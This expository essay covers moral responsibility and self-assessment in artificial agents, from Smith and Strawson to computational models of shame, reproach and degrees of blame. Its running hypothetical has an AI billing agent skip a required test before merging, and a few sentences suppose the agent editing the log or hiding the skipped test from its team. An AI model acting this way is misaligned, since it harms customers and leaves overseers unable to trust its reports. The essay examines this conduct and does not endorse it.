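# Moral agency in artificial agents: judging one's own blame and praise by a group's norms

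## What it means for an artificial agent to judge itself by a group's norms

An artificial agent is a program or robot that perceives a situation and chooses actions in it. Some work in groups with people or other agents, and groups have norms, which are rules that members expect one another to follow and may enforce. A moral agent is a being whose conduct others can properly judge right or wrong, and which can act on such judgements. When a machine breaks a group's norm, one can ask how people should judge it, how it would judge itself, and whether its judgement would match theirs.

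Suppose a software team of people and AI agents has a rule that nobody merges a change into the shared code until a fixed set of tests has passed. One of the agents, which looks after the billing system, merges a change without running one of the required tests. That night the system charges several hundred customers twice because of a fault that the skipped test would have caught.

### Four questions about one skipped test

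Four questions about an agent need separate answers: whether it broke a norm, whether it caused the harm, whether it is blameworthy (deserves blame, even if nobody blames it), and whether anyone does blame it. They need separate answers because a small change to the story can change one answer without changing the others.

| What happened | Did it break the norm? | Did it cause the harm? | Is it blameworthy? | Does anyone blame it? |
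|---|---|---|---|---|
| It skips the test to finish sooner, and a colleague finds the gap in the log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It skips the test to finish sooner, and nobody opens the log | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| It runs every test, all pass, a new kind of fault slips through, and a tired colleague blames it anyway | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| It skips the test to finish sooner, but the double charges come from someone else's change | Yes | No | For the breach, not for the charges | Quite possibly for both |

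In self-assessment, an agent judges whether it deserves blame or praise. The team can check the rule and the log to see whether the agent broke a norm, and can trace the charges to a piece of code to see what caused them. Neither check settles whether the agent deserves blame or praise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. The person caused the explosion, but it remains open whether they deserve blame for it.

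Deserving blame also differs in kind from receiving it. A reproach is blame that one member of a group directs at another. It is one form of sanction, which is a response by others that makes a behaviour more or less likely. Praise and exclusion are also sanctions. For the billing agent, exclusion might mean losing its permission to merge. But people also blame others without expressing it. Brink and Nelkin's *The Nature and Significance of Blame* identifies the core of blame as an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the belief that this person is blameworthy. On their account, the belief alone is not enough, since it makes sense to say that one judges a man blameworthy but does not blame him. A program that has only output "I am blameworthy" may have judged itself blameworthy, but it has not yet blamed itself.

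An agent can deserve blame even if its team says nothing. A colleague who skips the same test every Friday, for example, is badly placed to complain when the agent skips it. Philosophers say that such a person lacks the standing to blame, but this does not change what the agent deserves.

### When a breach deserves blame

Some conditions for blame concern the agent rather than the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) restricts blameworthiness to beings that can reflect on how to behave, reason about it and carry out a decision. This excludes mosquitoes and earthquakes, though they do harm. Children and psychopaths are harder cases. Whether a program qualifies is disputed, but this example assumes that the billing agent does, and that words such as "believe" and "reason" apply to it.

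Philosophers then usually require control and knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, Aristotle already required that the act originate in the agent, not in outside compulsion, and that the agent be aware of what it is doing. In the example, the agent lacked control if an administrator's script merged the change before the agent could start the test.

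A trickier case adapts one that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Suppose an agent merged untested code for its own reasons, but a colleague stood ready to rewrite its instructions and make it merge if it showed any sign of waiting. The agent could not have done otherwise, yet Frankfurt would hold it responsible. His critics ask how the colleague could know in advance what the agent would do. If earlier events already fixed its choice, people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not grant that it was responsible. If earlier events did not fix its choice, perhaps it could have done otherwise. Frankfurt answered by stressing the actual causes of the act. On his view, "I had no choice" is a poor excuse from an agent that acted for some other reason.

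The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) distinguishes several things an agent might not have known when it acted. It may not have known what it was doing, for example, if it issued a command that normally runs every test but a changed setting left one out. It may not have known that the act was wrong. Some philosophers require a belief that the act is wrong for the agent to be blameworthy, while others require only a grasp of the features that make it wrong, such as the risk that untested billing code takes people's money. An agent that knew about this risk but had never heard of the rule would escape blame only on the first view. The agent may also have failed to foresee the consequences, which raises the question of whether it must have foreseen double charges in particular or only that some customer might be harmed. Finally, some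 writers require the agent to have believed that a permissible alternative was open, such as waiting until morning for a test machine to become free.

Ignorance excuses an agent less when the agent is responsible for it. The encyclopedia's example is a man at a fitness centre who throws away the operating booklet unread, presses what he takes to be a light switch, and starts a treadmill with a woman standing on it. The billing agent would make a similar mistake if it started work without opening the team's guide for contributors. Most people would blame it for that, but the reasoning leads to a regress. If blame requires awareness, then the agent is to blame for leaving the guide unopened only if it knew at the time that this was wrong and might lead to trouble. If it did not know, the blame must rest on some earlier lapse that it knew was wrong, and there may be no such lapse. Michael Zimmerman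 and others have concluded that a good deal of ordinary blame is undeserved. Their opponents answer that a belief can count as awareness even when the agent is not thinking of it. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food still seems blameworthy, and if only conscious beliefs counted, anyone could escape blame by deliberately not thinking. The same dispute would arise over a rule that is in an artificial agent's stored instructions but plays no part in its choice.

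Zimmerman also holds, as does Ishtiyaque Haji, that an agent can be blameworthy without having done anything wrong. Suppose the team dropped the test requirement that afternoon, but the agent hadn't heard and skipped the test believing that doing so was wrong. It broke no norm, but on this view it is still blameworthy because it defied what it believed was required of it.

A justification shows that an act was right, whereas an excuse leaves it wrong. Merging at once may have been justified if attackers were already exploiting a hole in the billing system and the test takes two hours. According to *What Is an Excuse?* (2018), excusing conditions reflect considerations of fairness that limit how far blame is an appropriate response to wrongdoing. An agent would have something like an excuse if its two supervisors gave it contradictory orders about the test and it had no time to consult them.

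### Adam Smith's two courts

A classic source for the contrast between an agent's verdict on itself and the verdict of those around it is Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759. Smith argued that people want praise and also, separately, want to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if they never receive it. They also dread blame, and they dread being blameworthy even if nobody would ever find out. Praise and blame are the sentiments that other people actually have about our conduct, while praiseworthiness and blameworthiness concern the sentiments they ought to have.

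The praise someone receives differs from the praise he deserves whenever the public has its facts wrong. Smith thought that someone applauded for an act he did not perform, or for a motive he did not have, should take no satisfaction in it, because the applause is really for another person. Had the double charges never occurred, the team might have praised the billing agent for delivering early, but only an agent that had also run the tests would have deserved that praise.

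Smith described two courts that judge a person's conduct. The first is "the man without", meaning actual public opinion. A person can then appeal to "the man within", who takes the view of an impartial and well-informed spectator. This inner court still owes its existence to society. Smith wrote that a human being who grew up alone could no more think about the merit of his own conduct than about the beauty of his own face, because he would lack the mirror that other people provide. We must learn to see ourselves as others would before we can allow for what they do not know.

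For an artificial agent, predicting blame looks much like estimating blameworthiness, but only the second is self-assessment. Predicting blame means forecasting how teammates will react to the skipped test, while estimating blameworthiness means working out how fair teammates would react if they knew all the facts. An agent that learns only from its teammates' reactions may well learn only to predict blame. Smith also noted that a litigant who bribes his judges may win the case, but the ruling cannot assure him that he was in the right. Similarly, if an agent edits the log before anyone reads it, its teammates' approval cannot assure it that it acted rightly.

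In his view, undeserved blame affects us more than undeserved praise. A wise man rejects unearned praise but may still suffer badly from an unearned reproach. This is partly because pain is sharper than pleasure, and partly because people believe a man who disclaims a merit but may doubt him when he denies a crime. He may also doubt himself, since he can know exactly what he has done without knowing what he is capable of doing. Other people's opinions matter more to us the less certain we are of our own, which is why criticism upsets poets much more than mathematicians.

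A group's judgments can also be far from those of an impartial spectator. Smith observed that when nations are hostile, people admire an ambassador from their own country who dupes the foreign government. A judgment based on a group's norms inherits any faults in those norms. If the billing team had an understanding that nobody mentions double charges to customers, an agent that told them would be blameworthy by the team's norm but praiseworthy to most outsiders.

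### Resentment, indignation, guilt

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) turned attention from the judgement to the feelings that go with it. Reactive attitudes are people's responses to the good will, ill will or indifference that someone's conduct shows. If a man treads on your hand, it may hurt as much whether he did it by accident or out of malice, but you will resent the malice. Resentment belongs to the injured party, here the customer who paid twice. A colleague who lost nothing may feel indignation on the customer's behalf. When people feel guilt or remorse, they hold themselves to the same demand for regard towards others.

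Strawson also sorted the pleas that soften these attitudes into two kinds. A plea like "It didn't know" is a reason for the customer to drop the resentment over this one act but still treat the agent as responsible. A plea like "He's only a child" is a reason not to resent the agent at all and to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, which means seeing the other party as something to manage, treat or train. A team that responds to the double charges by adjusting the agent's settings, with no thought of reproach, has taken the objective attitude. Whether the agent has a capacity for guilt affects which response is apt. As *One Reactive Attitude to Rule Them All* points out, Strawson counted the lack of any capacity for self-reactive attitudes as grounds for exemption from the moral community, although he wrote very little about guilt itself.

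Guilt and shame are easy to confuse. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018) argue in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* that guilt concerns one's responsibility for something harmful, while shame concerns the gap between what one is and what one wants to be. Shame doesn't require responsibility, which is why people can be ashamed of their looks. Skipping one test could cause both guilt over having risked customers' money to save ten minutes and shame at not being the careful engineer one had hoped to be. One can also be ashamed of what people one identifies with have done, so a teammate who had no part in the billing change might feel shame too. Regret is only the wish that something had gone differently, so an agent that ran every test and still released the fault would have grounds for regret but not guilt.

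Many psychologists distinguish shame from guilt differently, holding that shame condemns the whole self and guilt a single act. Miceli and Castelfranchi object that people also feel guilty about being selfish and ashamed of one particular defect. They add that many of the supporting studies use the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, a questionnaire whose items already assume the self-versus-act distinction, so its results are weak evidence for it. They base their own view on conceptual argument and a reading of earlier experiments. I think their case is stronger against the old idea that shame is public and guilt private.

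People feel guilt or shame at others' condemnation only if they agree with it. A person who rejects the standard, or who thinks the judges have their facts wrong, will feel something else, perhaps fear or resentment. How each emotion affects behaviour is less settled. Guilt often leads people to repair the harm and sometimes to punish themselves, while shame often leads them to withdraw or try harder, but studies have found helpful and defensive behaviour after both.

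### Why praise is not blame in reverse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a minor wrong can earn blame, while minimally decent conduct does not seem to earn praise. The billing agent deserves no praise for running the required test on five hundred merges in a row, but it deserves blame if it skips the test on the next one.

One explanation starts from Jay Wallace's view, reported in Telech's *Praise*, that blame is tied to the violation of moral demands. Meeting a demand avoids blame but doesn't by itself earn praise. Telech treats praise as giving someone credit, and his example is a woman who spends hours of a busy week helping an asylum seeker with his application. The man's gratitude is the positive counterpart of resentment, and her colleague's approbation is the positive counterpart of indignation. In the software team, an agent might earn this kind of credit by writing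 an extra test that no rule required and catching a colleague's mistake with it.

Praise also depends on motive. Someone who returns a lost pet purely for the reward is entitled to it, but we need not think any better of him. Compliance can also earn credit when it is hard. Smith made self-approval proportional to the self-command that an act requires. In his example, a man who stays calm after losing a leg can applaud himself much more than one who stays calm after scratching his finger. Running the test while a manager presses for immediate release may therefore deserve some praise, if anything is hard for a program in the relevant sense. For these reasons, a designer cannot measure praise by reversing the sign on a measure of blame.

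### What the agent has and what its teammates have

The agent and its teammates judge the same skipped test on different evidence. The agent may have access to its own reasons, such as whether it skipped the test to save time or because it believed the test had already run. It may also have a record of the options it considered. Judgments about its control and knowledge depend on these facts, which observers have to infer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on blame, real blamers lack the omniscient narrator of philosophers' examples, and anger can cut short their search for an excuse.

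Even people, who have this inside view, are partial when they judge themselves. Smith argued that if we had a special faculty for perceiving the moral quality of our passions, we would judge ourselves more accurately than we judge others, because we see our own passions more closely. But passion distorts what we see while we act, and once it has passed, thinking ill of ourselves is so unpleasant that we look away from whatever counts against us. Errors in a program's account of its own reasons may have quite different causes.

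Teammates have the distance that Smith thought self-judgement lacks. They also have evidence that may never reach the agent, such as the customers' complaints or the weekend that the support staff lost. Teammates can also impose sanctions, whereas the agent may conclude that it deserves to lose its permission to merge but usually lacks the power to revoke it. The agent also cannot forgive itself on the customers' behalf. Strawson describes asking forgiveness as partly admitting that others might properly resent the attitude one showed and partly repudiating that attitude, and it is the others who decide whether to accept the repudiation.

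The agent's verdict on itself can still change what the others have reason to do. The philosopher Angela Smith, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that if a wrongdoer is already reproaching herself and trying to change, the person she wronged may no longer have grounds to blame her. If a billing agent reports its own skipped test before anyone opens the log, its teammates are in roughly the same position, provided they believe the report.

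## Simulated characters with pride, shame, admiration and reproach

People who program characters for games and training simulations had a practical reason to work out when an agent should feel ashamed. A virtual office worker who sees a colleague break a rule and doesn't react looks wrong to the player. To program the reaction, designers needed a theory that specified what triggers each emotion. Many took theirs from *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (1988), by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins.

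### Judging an act against a standard

The theory starts from appraisal, which means judging something by how it bears on what one cares about. Adam, Herzig and Longin (2009), in *A logical formalization of the OCC theory of emotions*, summarise its three branches. People judge events by their goals, which produces emotions such as joy and distress. They judge objects by their tastes, which produces love and hate. And they judge actions by their standards, which include the norms of their group. The last branch contains four emotions:

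| | One's own act | Another's act |
|---|---|---|
| The act meets the standard | Pride | Admiration |
| The act falls short of it | Shame | Reproach |

Some emotions combine two branches. Anger is reproach plus distress at the result, and remorse is shame plus distress. Reproach and anger therefore differ in much the same way as Strawson's indignation and resentment.

"Shame" has a wider meaning here than it had for Miceli and Castelfranchi. It covers any disapproval of one's own act, including much of what they call guilt. Ortony (2025) defends this way of classifying emotions in *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, arguing that theorists should define a type of emotion by the appraisal behind it because everyday words match the types badly. English, for example, has a dozen words for kinds of anger and only one for relief.

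Disapproval doesn't always produce an emotion. In Ortony's example, someone of modest means feels nothing when about to lose a one-dollar bet but would be anxious about losing five hundred dollars. The threshold for emotion lies somewhere between the two sums. Surprise also matters, since few people are proud of obeying the law on an ordinary day. The 1988 theory allows for pride and shame over other people's acts too. A father can be proud when his son passes a hard examination, and fans can be proud of their rugby team. Ortony, Clore and Collins handled these cases with a variable called strength of unit, which measures how strongly someone identifies with the person who acted.

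They hoped that an AI system could use the theory to reason about emotion, a more modest aim than giving the system emotions. Ortony now lists conscious experience among the necessary features of an emotion and holds that nothing without a mind can have one. So in the programs below, "shame" means a variable and how the program uses it.

### From a cigarette to a frown

In 2013, Ferreira, Mascarenhas and colleagues used the theory in *An Agent Model for the Appraisal of Normative Events* to make characters react to a broken smoking ban. The user's avatar sits in a virtual bar that has a no-smoking sign. Two friends sit at the avatar's table and two strangers sit further away. After some small talk, one of the four lights a cigarette because its goal of smoking outweighs the norm, and the others respond.

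Before a character can respond, it has to work out that someone has broken a norm. It starts with a role library, which lists the conditions under which someone takes on and gives up each role, and the norms that come with it. For example, anyone in the driver's seat of a car becomes a driver and is bound by the traffic laws until they get out. A norm library records whether each norm is an obligation or a prohibition, which role it binds, when it becomes active and when it expires, what behaviour it concerns, and how salient it is. The paper's worked example is the duty to stop at a red light, with a salience of 0.9. Written in the same form, the rule in the bar might be a prohibition that binds customers while they are indoors.

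Library entries are abstract, so when the conditions for one hold, the character makes a copy and fills in specific names, such as those of the customer and the bar. It keeps these copies for itself and everyone it knows about, and checks them against what happens. A customer breaks a prohibition as soon as the forbidden condition becomes true, in this case by lighting up. The character counts an obligation as broken only if it expires before the other party has fulfilled it.

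This model leaves out some of the hard cases about the billing agent. Characters always know which role they occupy, and the designer must ensure that a role's norms don't conflict, so the model doesn't cover an agent with contradictory orders from two supervisors. A character can mark a norm as "rejected", but it still checks for breaches of that norm, and the label doesn't distinguish a smoker who thinks the ban is unjust from one who just wants a cigarette.

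When a character detects a breach of a norm, it computes three quantities. The first, blameworthiness, depends on the salience of the norm, the cost of the action, and the offender's intention and responsibility. The second, expectation deviation, measures how surprising the act was. These two together set the basic strength of the emotion. The third, the bond between the character and the offender, determines which emotion the character feels.

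Salience fits awkwardly into a measure of blameworthiness. Ferreira and colleagues describe it as how operative and relevant a norm is within a group, and it depends on, among other things, how often and how severely people punish breaches. If the bar's customers stopped complaining about smoke, the norm against smoking would become less salient, and the characters would compute a lower blameworthiness for the same cigarette. In Adam Smith's terms, the number partly tracks the blame people give, although blameworthiness means the blame someone deserves.

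### Friend, stranger and self

The formula for the bond U is

U = D·W_D + A·W_A

where D is how similar the character considers the offender to be, judged by attributes such as gender, religion and nationality, and A is how much it likes the offender. Both run from −1 to 1, and the weights W_D and W_A add up to 1. If the act is blameworthy and U is above a threshold, which the designers set at 0.5, the character responds with shame. Below the threshold it responds with reproach. For a praiseworthy act the same test separates pride from admiration.

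The next table uses invented weights of 0.4 for similarity and 0.6 for liking, and invented values for everyone except the character itself. For the self, the model fixes D and A at 1, so U is always 1.

| Who lights the cigarette | D | A | U | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character itself | 1 | 1 | 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00 | Shame |
| A friend | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 + 0.48 = 0.68 | Shame |
| A stranger | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 + 0 = 0.08 | Reproach |
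| A compatriot it dislikes | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.36 − 0.30 = 0.06 | Reproach |

*Blame on Them, Shame on Us*, a shorter paper by the same group (Ferreira, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2013), states the rule in words: an agent can feel shame if the offender is itself or someone it likes or respects, and reproach otherwise.

The bar scene had four versions, which varied who smoked and how salient the smoking ban was. When a friend smoked and the ban was highly salient, the other friend at the table expressed shame, while the two strangers looked over, frowned and gestured in annoyance. When a stranger smoked under the same highly salient ban, the smoker's companion showed shame and the avatar's friends frowned. In the two low-salience versions, blameworthiness was too low to trigger any display of emotion, so everybody just looked at the smoker.

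Each of 301 participants, from twenty-six countries and with an average age of 24.5, saw one randomly chosen version. They rated on seven-point scales how much shame and anger the leftmost character, one of the avatar's friends, seemed to feel, and how much of each they felt themselves. They saw more shame in this character when a friend smoked and more anger when a stranger did. Both ratings were higher when the norm was salient. Friendship had a far larger effect than salience. For shame, the F statistic, which compares the variation due to a factor with the leftover noise, was 125.4 for friendship and 11.1 for salience. The emotions participants saw in the character correlated with the ones they reported feeling.

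Ferreira and colleagues also report that, unexpectedly, participants saw less shame after a friend's breach than after a stranger's when the norm had low salience, with a similar reversal for anger. They suggest that we forgive our friends' minor lapses but get angrier when a friend hurts us personally. The printed statistics don't fit a reversal. Let *a* be the gap in perceived shame between the friend and stranger versions when the norm is salient, and *b* the same gap when it isn't. In a standard analysis, the main effect of friendship depends on *a* + *b* and the interaction on *a* − *b*, with the same margin of error for both. If the gaps had opposite signs, the interaction would be larger than the main effect. Instead it is about a fifth of the main effect for shame (24.7 against 125.4) and less than a third for anger (24.1 against 86.2). More likely, friendship had an effect in the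 same direction at both levels, but a weaker one at low salience, and the paper reports the low-salience direction backwards.

The characters in the low-salience versions showed no emotion, yet participants still saw more shame in a smoker's friend than in someone watching a stranger. They were inferring the emotion from the situation. Some may have projected their own reactions onto the characters, which makes the correlation between the emotions participants saw and those they felt weaker evidence for the model. The questionnaire also asked about anger, which the underlying theory defines as reproach plus distress, so it did not measure reproach on its own.

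### The self as closest acquaintance

The ratings all concerned a bystander, and nobody was asked whether the smoker looked ashamed. The model can also produce the smoker's response, but it treats the self as the closest possible acquaintance. Suppose the character has a twin whom it resembles in every attribute and likes as much as it can like anyone. D, A and U are then all 1, and the character responds to the twin's smoking exactly as it would to its own.

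The calculation of blameworthiness includes the offender's responsibility, which plays the same part whoever is judging. The bond term does not represent the fact that the character itself lit the cigarette and ought to put it out. The bond also does not affect the basic strength of the response, so a character could be as ashamed of a friend who barely clears the threshold as of itself.

One might defend the design by pointing out that people do feel ashamed of others. *Pride, Shame, and Group Identification* (Salice and Montes Sánchez, 2016) offers an account of this that separates the object of the emotion from its cause. A scientist who wins a Nobel Prize is proud of herself because of the prize. If her daughter wins it, the cause is the daughter's achievement, but the object is still the mother, who now sees herself as a member of the winner's family. Similarly, I can be ashamed of myself,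 as a member of a group, because of something another member did.

On this view it is right that a friend's cigarette can produce shame. The formula gets other cases wrong, though, because group membership and liking can come apart. Salice and Montes Sánchez argue that a person needn't want to identify with a group in order to do so, and can feel trapped by a social identity. A tourist may squirm at the behaviour of loud compatriots precisely because she can't stand them and belongs with them anyway. In the last row of the table above, dislike cancels similarity and the character feels only reproach. The formula also has no place for the difference between being ashamed as an individual who did something and being ashamed as a member of a group in which someone else did. (Whether language models show shame for a fellow group member is a separate, experimental matter.)

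Adam and colleagues drew the line between self and other much more sharply, in a logic of belief, desire and action. Written half in words, their definition of shame for an agent *i* that performs an action *α* with result *φ* is:

An agent *i* feels shame when it believes that it has just done an action *α* and that *φ* is now true. It must also believe that, before it acted, *α* ideally would not have led to *φ*, and that it thought at the time that *α* would probably not lead to *φ*.

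For the billing agent, *α* is merging the change and *φ* is that untested code is live. The agent is ashamed if it believes that it merged the code, that by its own standards this shouldn't have happened, that it wouldn't have expected this of itself, and that the untested code is live. Reproach has the same conditions, except that a different agent acted. Pride and admiration differ from shame and reproach only in that the result ideally should have come about.

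Two theorems in this logic concern self-assessment. The first is that an agent's reproach of itself is logically equivalent to shame. The second is that an agent can believe others reproach it without being ashamed. The proof of the second uses a pupil whose teacher scolds him for wearing clothes the school doesn't allow, but who isn't ashamed of wearing them. Smith also distinguished being blamed by others from blaming oneself.

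Adam and colleagues left out strength of unit, the degree to which someone identifies with another person or a group, because it was too complex for their framework. Their agents therefore can't be ashamed of a friend or proud of a rugby team. The framework also captures only part of responsibility. It treats every action as intentional by definition and counts a sneeze as an event, which gives agents a kind of control over their actions. But its formal language can't express counterfactuals such as "if I had not merged the code, the customers would not have paid twice", and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their account of responsibility incomplete. They also assume that all agents perceive correctly who has done what, so a billing agent built on this logic could never wrongly believe that it had already run the test, or hide from its team that it had skipped it.

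The condition about surprise causes more trouble. It is included because people often break rules without feeling ashamed. But suppose an agent skips the test every Friday. By the fifth week it fully expects to skip it, so under the definition it can no longer be ashamed, and its teammates, who expect it too, can no longer reproach it. This is plausible as a description of how feelings wear off, but badly wrong as a guide to what the agent deserves, since making a habit of skipping tests doesn't excuse it.

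Standards raise a similar difficulty, because the logic assumes that an agent that believes something to be ideal has adopted it as its own standard. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. It excludes agents that know their team's norm but don't accept it, which are the agents most likely to judge themselves differently from how the team judges them.

### Deciding whether to speed

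The characters in the bar feel emotions after they act, but an agent can also predict how it would feel and let that influence what it does. *Exploring the Relationship Between Emotions and Norms in Decision-Making Processes* (Taverner, Cordova and colleagues, 2024) proposes such an agent. Before breaking a norm, it estimates its self-image, meaning the pride or guilt it would feel, and its social image, meaning the gratitude or disgust it can expect from others. The distinction resembles Smith's between the man within and the man without.

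Their example is a driver in a zone with a limit of 60 kilometres per hour. The driver's mood runs from −1 for displeasure to 1 for pleasure, and it has separate tendencies towards pride and guilt. Self-image comes from two formulas:

- if it complies: (mood + pride tendency)²
- if it breaks the norm: 1 − (mood + guilt tendency)²

The agent calculates its social image from its memory of how many positive and negative reactions its actions drew from others in each cycle of the program. It averages the positive reactions over the cycles and divides by the number of other agents to get its social image if it complies. It does the same with the negative reactions to get its social image if it breaks the norm. It then multiplies self-image, social image and expected utility by weights for how much each matters to it, adds them up for both options, and complies if complying scores at least as high.

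Taverner and colleagues give the example of a conscientious driver among four other agents, with strong tendencies to both pride and guilt (1 each). The driver received one positive and two negative reactions in the first cycle, two of each in the second, and one of each in the third. Its weights are 0.75 for self-image, 0.9 for social image and 0.5 for utility.

| | Comply | Break the limit |
|---|---|---|
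| Self-image | (0.5 + 1)² = 2.25 | 1 − (0.5 + 1)² = −1.25 |
| Social image | 4 ÷ (3 × 4) = 0.33 | 5 ÷ (3 × 4) = 0.42 |
| Expected utility | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Weighted total | 1.69 + 0.30 + 0.13 = 2.11 | −0.94 + 0.38 + 0.38 = −0.19 |

The driver keeps to the limit although speeding has the higher utility. A second driver has the same pride but little guilt (0.1), and weights self-image and social image at only 0.1 each. For this driver, complying scores 0.383 and speeding scores 0.48, so it speeds.

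The arithmetic has two oddities. The first driver's mood is 0 in the text but 0.5 in the calculation. With 0, the totals would be about 1.18 for complying and 0.75 for speeding, so the driver would still comply, but by a much smaller margin. The second oddity matters more: the formula adds expected disgust, a positive number, to the score for breaking the norm, so the more disgust an agent expects, the more attractive speeding becomes. If the weight the second driver gives its social image rises from 0.1 to 0.9, it scores 0.65 for complying and 0.81 for speeding, so caring more about what others think makes it more inclined to speed. If the formula subtracted the disgust, speeding would score 0.06 and the driver would slow down. The only mistake may be a plus sign that should be a minus sign. A simulation would probably have exposed it, but the paper's only evidence is the two drivers, with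 no simulation and no test with people.

A deeper limitation is that the formulas for self-image include nothing about the norm, so an agent with a given mood and temperament anticipates the same guilt for driving at 65 as for driving through a crowd. Taverner and colleagues acknowledge that their default values don't distinguish between kinds of norms, and they want future versions to account for a norm's importance and the agent's past experience with it. Until then, the self-image term describes the agent's temperament, and turning it into a judgement of a particular act would require further terms, such as the salience in the bar model.

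### Four hundred agents in a queue

Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) tested an earlier system, *Noe*, in a simulation of 400 agents that travel between their homes and a grocery store. Each agent has a health score out of 100, which falls by one point per step and rises when the agent eats. An agent dies if its score reaches zero. The store serves eight customers at a time while the rest wait outside, and the only norm is to wait in line. An agent that jumps the queue gets food sooner and makes the others wait longer.

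Agents respond with negative emotion to those they see jump the queue and with positive emotion to those that stay in line. Each emotion is a number that fades after two steps. A Noe agent considers the emotions of the agents around it when it chooses an action. After acting, it rewards or penalises itself according to whether it followed the norm, a method other researchers have used to model guilt in games. Tzeng and colleagues compared a society of Noe agents with three others: one of obedient agents, which always queue; one of anarchic agents, which jump the queue when they can't get food; and one of sanctioning agents, which have no emotions but reward and punish one another directly and learn from it. Results are averaged over ten runs of 3,000 steps.

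| Society | Compliance with the norm | Deaths (of 400) | Average health | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient | Always | 55.3 | 79.3 | 8.95 |
| Anarchic | 22% | 81.6 | 79.5 | 5.45 |
| Sanctioning | 88% | 169.3 | 86.3 | 2.55 |
| Noe | 99% | 54.0 | 79.0 | 8.95 |

Noe agents complied more than sanctioning agents and settled into the norm much faster, after about 100 steps rather than 1,500. Of the three societies that could break the norm, theirs had by far the fewest deaths but also the longest waits. In the sanctioning society, while the norm was spreading, agents that had already learned to queue starved as agents that hadn't went ahead of them. More than two fifths of that population died, and the survivors were healthier than the Noe agents because they had the store largely to themselves.

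The anarchic society had a quarter of the sanctioning society's compliance but half its deaths. Evidently, a norm that most agents follow and some exploit can be worse than one that hardly any follow. The Noe society did well because nearly everyone complied almost from the beginning, which is also why its results nearly match those of agents that had no choice but to comply.

The emotions' contribution to these results is less clear. Noe agents differ from sanctioning agents both in responding to emotions and in estimating the consequences of keeping or breaking the norm. The simulation gives a penalty of 500 for death and 1 for breaking the norm, so foresight alone might account for much of the difference in deaths. Tzeng and colleagues partly attribute the sanctioning society's losses to its failure to consider severe consequences. The experiment didn't include a society with foresight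 but no emotions, which would have separated the two effects.

In their simulation, Tzeng and colleagues also assume that an agent which receives negative emotions from others will develop negative feelings about itself, such as shame or guilt, and that everyone expresses emotions honestly and reads them correctly. An agent that others blamed by mistake would therefore feel ashamed by mistake, and it couldn't appeal to a better-informed judge. These assumptions rule out a case like the one Adam and colleagues describe, in which a teacher scolds a pupil who isn't ashamed.

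*Normative Emotional Agents* (Argente, Del Val and colleagues, 2020) reviews the field and illustrates it with taxi drivers who wait in line for customers. When a driver goes straight to the front, the others may respond with anger or reproach. Depending on its personality, the offender may be ashamed or pleased with the extra fare. *Introducing norms in the reasoning cycle of emotional aware Jason agents* (Pérez, Argente and colleagues, 2022) also builds on the idea that feelings after an act can lead an agent to adopt a norm as a principle of its own.

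The taxi example shows how that could go wrong. Under the Scottish licensing rules that Argente and colleagues cite, a driver further back may take a passenger after telling the passenger that the first taxi has priority. Other drivers still frown on this. A driver that suffers from its colleagues' rejection may come to accept their norm, while one that enjoys the money may adopt the principle of putting its own profit first. Each would then sincerely judge itself by the standard it had adopted, and the second would feel proud of an act for which its colleagues reproach it.

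## Calculating a degree of blame in a group

The driver deciding whether to speed expected the same guilt whatever harm speeding might do. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) instead calculates blame from what an agent believed its action would bring about and what it would have had to give up to take a better action. The result is a number from 0 to 1 for a given action and outcome. An agent and its teammates can each apply the formula to the agent's conduct and get different numbers.

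### A causal model with three variables

The calculation starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations for how some of them depend on others. For the billing agent, three variables are enough. F is 1 if the change contains a fault that the test would catch, T is 1 if the agent runs the test, and D is 1 if customers pay twice. Each is otherwise 0. Factors outside the model fix F, the agent chooses T, and D follows from the equation

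D = F × (1 − T)

That night, F was 1 and T was 0, so D was 1. To find out what would have happened if T had been 1, we keep F at 1 and recalculate D, which becomes 0. The logic of Adam and colleagues could not express this kind of counterfactual.

Before it merges, the agent doesn't know whether F is 0 or 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent this uncertainty by assigning a probability to each situation the agent considers possible. These probabilities are the core of the agent's epistemic state, which is what it believes about the effects of its actions.

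Causation needs a more careful definition than a simple counterfactual, which sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken either way, so a simple counterfactual test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw didn't cause it to break. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner hold fixed the fact that Billy didn't throw, and ask what would have happened if Suzy hadn't either. The bottle would have stayed intact, so her throw counts as a cause.

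The degree of blame depends only on what the agent believed beforehand, not on who caused the outcome. If someone else's change caused the double charges, the agent that skipped its test is still blamed to the same degree. For this reason, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate ingredients of moral responsibility, and they give no rule for combining them. They cite work by the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was mainly by the agent's state of mind, but also consider the outcome when deciding on punishment.

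### The formula

The first quantity, delta (δ), measures how much more likely the agent's action *a* made the outcome than an alternative *a′* would have:

δ = max(0, probability of the outcome given *a* − probability of the outcome given *a′*)

Blame is therefore specific to an outcome. Suppose six people will die if nobody pulls a lever, and pulling it only cuts the sixth person's risk of death from 1 to 0.2. Someone who doesn't pull the lever has a δ of 0.8 for the sixth person's death and 0 for each of the other five.

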